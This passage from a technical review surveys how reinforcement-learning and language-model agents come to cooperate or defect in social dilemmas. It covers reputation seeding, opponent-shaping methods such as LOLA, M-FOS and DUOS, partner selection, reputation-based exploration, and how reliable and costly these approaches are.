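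The results for chicken show how easily that starting point can change. When S stood for swerving and G for going straight, the ten seeds split evenly between the two learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues then gave one learner a count of earlier outcomes in the game, and four out of five runs ended in its favour. When they also changed the other learner's letters to N and M, all five runs ended in that learner's favour, even though the first still had the count. The new letters had changed how often the second learner swerved at the start of training, and learning then amplified the difference.

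A similar bias may explain the stag hunt result. With payoffs of (4, 0, 3, 1), the break-even probability is one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If the two equilibria were equally likely, the chance that both agents would end up hunting stag in at most one of ten runs would be about 1%. The model may have begun with a preference for the letter H, which stood for hare. Repeating the experiment with other letters would test this.

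Sampling noise might still lead language models to stop defecting, as it did with Barfuss and Meylahn's Q-learners after about 100,000 rounds or more. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran their models for at most about 150,000 rounds, without a fixed exploration rate. Once the models almost always defected, they had hardly any experience of cooperation to learn from. The experiments therefore show that training leads to defection, but not whether the agents would ever stop defecting.

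### Results with newer models

The donor-game and convention results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the donor game with the models of 2026. The training experiments mostly used models with 2 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. It is therefore unknown how often the largest current models would split between regimes, with or without such training.

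Newer studies find that the choice of model still matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between generations of models, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports differences between Chinese laboratories. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends evolutionary experiments to newer models from several providers.

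There is little reason to assume that more capable models will cooperate more reliably. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which better reasoning did not consistently produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

Comparisons between models also need to vary the prompt, since a change of letters can reverse the outcome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a suitable design, which keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the agents' personas and memory format and the description of the game. Each condition has 30 runs, six times as many as each model had in the donor game.

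## Which design choices make cooperation more reliable?

Cooperation is most reliable when mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because the random seed then has little effect on the outcome. Few design choices remove that equilibrium. Most make more starting points lead to cooperation, help agents enter the cooperative basin later in training, or make them less likely to leave it.

| What changes | Examples | When it fails |
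|---|---|---|
| Size of the cooperative basin | Fixed agents that reciprocate, learners that anticipate each other's learning | There are too few reciprocators, or partners learn in unexpected ways |
| Chance of entering it | Training on altered payoffs first, small batches, choice of partners | Agents explore too little or are all alike |
| Chance of leaving it | Large batches or little exploration once agents cooperate | The same settings also keep defectors defecting |

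Noise usually affects both how often agents start cooperating and how often they stop. If a pair leaves defection once every 100,000 rounds on average and leaves cooperation once every 900,000, it cooperates 90% of the time in the long run. If more noise doubles both rates, the pair reaches cooperation sooner but still cooperates 90% of the time. To raise that share, a remedy has to change one rate proportionally more than the other.

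Some methods from earlier sections do not fit this scheme neatly. Other-Play makes agents from different runs compatible but gives selfish agents no reason to cooperate. Separate networks for groups of agents reduced the harm from exploration but lowered cooperation overall.

### Adding agents that always reciprocate

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied ten Q-learners that met at random and played a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 so that its partner receives b = 5. Each agent had a good or bad reputation. Its reputation became good if it cooperated with a partner with a good reputation or defected against a partner with a bad one, and bad otherwise. If all agents cooperate only with partners who have good reputations, none gains by deviating.

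Evolutionary models with this reputation rule predict cooperation of about 70–75%. On average over 20 seeds, the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than when everyone always received a bad reputation. Even with b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Always defecting remains an equilibrium under the rule, and the learners usually ended up there.

The researchers then replaced some learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners in good standing. Cooperation jumped once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the learners adopted the same strategy.

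A rough calculation reproduces this threshold. Suppose 20% of a large population reciprocates and the rest always defect. Defectors gain a good reputation whenever they defect against a partner with a bad one, so about 44% of them have a good reputation at any time. A learner that copies the reciprocators always has a good reputation, so it receives their help in 20% of rounds instead of the defectors' average of 9%. This raises its payoff by about 0.56 per round. But it also has to help everyone with a good reputation, who make up 56% of the population, and this lowers its payoff by 0.56. The two amounts are equal when the share of reciprocators is c/b.

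Above that share, always defecting is no longer the best reply even if all other learners defect, so seeding removes the defecting equilibrium. The same formula gives a threshold of 25% in the standard donation game and 50% when b is twice c, but the experiments with fixed agents only used b = 5. The fixed agents also have to reciprocate, because if they cooperated with everyone, defectors would benefit from them as much as cooperators do.

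Anastassacos and colleagues also tried adding a reward for how well an agent's strategy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some learners cooperated with partners labelled good and others with partners labelled bad. Either convention works if everyone follows it, as with left and right in the corridor. When fixed agents were added to settle what the labels meant, making them 5% of the population was enough to bring cooperation to at least 90%.

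Seeding worked much less well when agents had to judge each other's reputations themselves. They received no reward for judging well, and cooperation among the learners was only 30% with half of the population fixed. The additional reward raised cooperation to 80%.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

A designer can also give each learner a reason to reciprocate, instead of adding reciprocators. Ordinary learners treat their partner's strategy as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a rule that accounts for how the partner will learn. Each agent optimises the result it would get after its partner has taken one ordinary learning step (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022).

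Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted rewards. Agent 1 updates its strategy by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. The first added term is ordinary policy gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 1 benefits from a change in its partner's strategy by how much agent 1 can influence the partner's next learning step.

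Suppose that in the standard donation game, agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. The partner cooperates in a share y of rounds, and each agent's objective is its average payoff. Agent 1 earns an average of 4y − [q + (p − q)y] per round, and the partner earns 4[q + (p − q)y] − y.

If p, q and y all start at 0.5, ordinary learning lowers p and q at the same rate, with both derivatives at −0.5, because agent 1 treats its partner as fixed and cooperating reduces its own payoff. But raising p increases the partner's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 4, and raising q reduces it at the same rate. Agent 1's payoff also rises at a rate of 4 as the partner cooperates more. Accounting for the partner's learning therefore adds 16η to the derivative for p and subtracts 16η from the derivative for q. With η = 0.1, the totals are +1.1 for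 p and −2.1 for q, so agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat.

Even an ordinary learner gains by cooperating with agent 1 once p exceeds q by more than 1/4. This threshold equals c/b, as does the threshold for seeding.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. They ran each pairing 50 times, calculating the derivatives either exactly or from sampled games.

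| Both agents use | Play consistent with tit-for-tat | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary learning, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The rewards suggest that a minority of the sampled LOLA runs probably still ended in defection. If every run ended in either full cooperation or full defection, LOLA's average reward of −1.17 would mean that 83% of runs cooperated, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The actual standard deviation is nearly as large. The tit-for-tat figures are less informative because they can't be the shares of runs that ended in cooperation, since ordinary learners earned almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

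LOLA can also make agents less likely to stop cooperating. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studies agents that can respond to their partner's current choice. Ordinary and LOLA learners that started close to a reciprocal strategy both cooperated at first. LOLA's extra term kept the agents responding to each other almost all the time, which preserves the partner's reason to cooperate.

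In the Coin Game, where agents can take their own or their partner's coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's strategy from its behaviour. Ordinary learners picked up coins indiscriminately.

### Methods since LOLA

Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that LOLA requires knowledge of the partner's learning rule, relies on derivatives that are very noisy when agents estimate them from samples, and looks only one learning step ahead. *COLA* (2022) adds that two LOLA agents each wrongly treat the other as an ordinary learner, ignoring that the other is also trying to influence its partner's learning. This can push them away from equilibria where they should stay.

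Later methods relax these requirements. M-FOS, from 2022, treats a series of games as a single task in which the agent repeatedly chooses its next strategy. The agent can therefore accept a loss now if doing so changes what its partner learns over many games. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an unbiased method that needs no higher derivatives. Its agents observe long histories that contain traces of how the partner is learning. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained with varied partners also act on their own history.

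Advantage Alignment, the method that made most language-model runs cooperate in Trust-and-Split, only changes how an agent scores its actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula as

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t)

where Aᵢ(t) is how much better agent i's expected reward is after the moves at time t than it was before, and β sets how much agent i considers the others. The first sum covers the other agents j and the second covers earlier times k. The part in square brackets measures how well agent i has done so far. Because the sum over j can include any number of agents, the method is not limited to pairs.

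The newest approach is to learn the update rule through training. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to update an agent's strategy after each 20-round match, based on the agent's own experience. Their method, DUOS, gave 40% of the training weight to games between copies of the agent, 40% to games against ordinary learners and 20% to games against partners that almost always cooperated or defected. They then trained the rule further against opponents that had learned to exploit it.

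In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of DUOS started from random strategies and cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Pairs from different training seeds behaved similarly. These results are unusually consistent, but Lee and colleagues used only five seeds. During training, they also gave each copy the average of the two copies' rewards, which directly encouraged cooperation, so the result doesn't show that purely selfish training would produce the same rule.

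Other methods proved hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues excluded two from their comparison after the following checks:

- LOQA, which influences the partner through estimates of its action values, reproduced its published result on one of three seeds with the settings in its paper, and on none of three with those in its released code.
- Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its creators had not released code for this experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it.

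The rebuilt version may have differed from the original in an important detail. Even if it didn't, the Wilson interval for six failures includes success rates of up to 39%. Published learning curves can therefore make these methods seem to succeed more often than they do.

### Letting agents choose their partners

Agents with ordinary learning rules can also leave mutual defection if cooperators attract more partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with 20 Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 4, 1). Before each game, an agent saw every other agent's last move and picked a partner, who could not refuse. Over 14 runs, the learners went through four stages:

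1. They learned to defect, because they did not yet know how to choose partners.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they increasingly picked agents that had just cooperated and exploited them.
3. After about 5,000 episodes, more of them learned to retaliate, so exploitation paid less.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most played tit-for-tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

With random partners, the agents learned to defect and never recovered.

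The agents made a random move with probability 0.05. With more exploration, they went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Exploration thus helps agents find cooperation but disrupts it afterwards. A rate that starts high and then falls might do better, but the study tested only fixed rates.

The payoffs may have helped too. No payoff is below 0, so an agent never loses by being picked for an extra game. In the standard donation game, a cooperator would lose 1 each time an exploiter picked it, and might learn to defect to avoid being picked. Because the number of games varies, adding a constant to all payoffs could change the result.

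When tit-for-tat players punish a defector by defecting, they also hurt themselves, because others see only the defection and avoid them. Unconditional cooperators therefore earned the most in the third stage, although they depended on others to punish defectors. In the evolving populations described earlier, such cooperators eventually let defectors back in. The simulations did not show defectors returning, but unconditional cooperators did become more common once defectors were rare.

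Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when changing partners helps cooperation. Their agents play a donation game, and each has a single probability of cooperating, so they cannot reciprocate. Under one rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated in the last round; otherwise, each agent gets a new partner at random.

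Over two rounds, cooperating costs an agent c each time. Cooperating in the first round lets it keep a partner that also cooperated, and such a partner is more likely than average to cooperate again. The expected improvement equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Learning therefore favours cooperation when

b × variance > 2c

If all agents are alike, the variance in their probability of cooperating is zero, and a new partner is no worse than the old one. If half of them cooperate 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the variance is 0.16, so b has to exceed 12.5c. This variance can't exceed 1/4, so two rounds can be enough only if b is more than 8c. Russell and colleagues state the weaker requirement b > 4c. Longer episodes relax this condition.

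Keeping pairs together only if both defected works equally well over two rounds, because defectors must then play each other again. If pairs always stay together or always separate, everyone learns to defect.

The formula also explains why cooperation doesn't take over completely. As more agents cooperate, the variance eventually shrinks, and so does the advantage of keeping a good partner. Russell and colleagues found that, in the long run, agents cluster near either full cooperation or full defection. This split can exist within one population, unlike the split between seeds.

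Random variation in learning can create the necessary differences. In one set of 30 simulations with 1,000 agents, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so the formula required a variance of 0.067. A cooperative cluster formed even though the initial variance was only 0.05. In another test, all agents started with a 50% chance of cooperating, and raising the learning rate was enough for a cooperative cluster to form. With a higher learning rate, each random experience changes an agent more, so identical agents soon become different.

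### Exploring less with a good reputation

Partner choice worked best with moderate exploration because all agents explored equally, whether they were cooperating or defecting. If cooperators explored less than defectors, exploration could help agents stop defecting without disrupting cooperation as much.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, tested a version of this with 40,000 Q-learners on a lattice. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperation raised its reputation on a scale from 0 to 100, and defection lowered it. At the strongest setting, an agent's exploration rate was

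ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh d)

where ε₀ is the baseline rate and d is the agent's reputation minus its neighbours' average, divided by 100. With a baseline of 2%, an agent 50 points above its neighbours explores 0.3% of the time, and one 50 points below explores 12% of the time.

Averaged over 20 runs, this rule produced more cooperation than a fixed rate, and the reverse rule produced less. The benefit was greater when agents with a poor reputation gained more by cooperating and those with a good reputation lost more by defecting. Li and colleagues do not report how much the runs differed.

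The rule resembles Bergin and Lipman's example, where cooperation became the long-run outcome because errors were rarer under it. But here the exploration rate depends on how an agent's reputation differs from its neighbours'. Agents therefore explore at the baseline rate whenever everyone has the same reputation, whether good or bad. The rule can protect cooperators among defectors, but it doesn't make universal defection easier to leave than universal cooperation. A rule based only on each agent's own reputation might make it easier.

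The baseline exploration rate still matters. Cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased from very low levels, fell sharply at intermediate levels, which were the most harmful, and then approached 50% as behaviour became random. The partner-selection results also showed that a little exploration helped and more did harm.

Most of the cooperation in the main simulations came more directly from a reward for reputation itself. Moving from the worst to the best reputation was worth 3.84 per round, while the game's maximum payoff was 2.56. Without this reward, cooperation was much lower, although the exploration rule still increased it. Across a wide range of settings, cooperation settled near 60%, with cooperators and defectors alternating in a checkerboard pattern.

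### What these remedies cost

Learning to cooperate takes longer than learning to defect. Learning-aware methods can move much of this extra learning to an earlier training phase. Lee and colleagues trained a version of DUOS only with copies of itself, using 256,000 simulated learning histories of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After that, two agents starting with random strategies needed about ten matches, or 200 rounds, to cooperate fully. A comparable version of M-FOS trained on about 2.8 million histories.

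Several methods also use information that a competitor would be unlikely to provide. LOLA needs its partner's payoffs and either its partner's strategy or an estimate of it. Another method in the same comparison, Reciprocator, played 2,048 practice matches against its partner before every update.

A learner that can steer its partner towards cooperation can also exploit that partner. The next table shows average rewards per round from the tournament by Lee and colleagues, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The LOLA agents had to infer their partner's strategy.

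| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS | LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS | M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| LOLA | M-FOS | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | Ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

LOLA came close to mutual cooperation with ordinary learners. DUOS instead got them to cooperate in 93% of rounds by the end while cooperating in only 16% itself, which left them earning slightly less than they would have from mutual defection. When Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final strategy from the first match onward, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS therefore gets its partner to cooperate by changing its own strategy over the course of the matches.

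In the original LOLA experiments, agents did better by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, whichever of the two their partner used. This gives agents a selfish reason to adopt a learning-aware method, which could help such methods spread. But if everyone switches, they will cooperate only if their methods work together. M-FOS averaged less than 2 when paired with LOLA, even though both methods take the partner's learning into account.

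The problem was worse in chicken, where two players who swerve earn 3 each and two who go straight earn nothing. M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, had both trained against ordinary learners, which swerve. When the two played each other, both kept going straight, and they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 per round.
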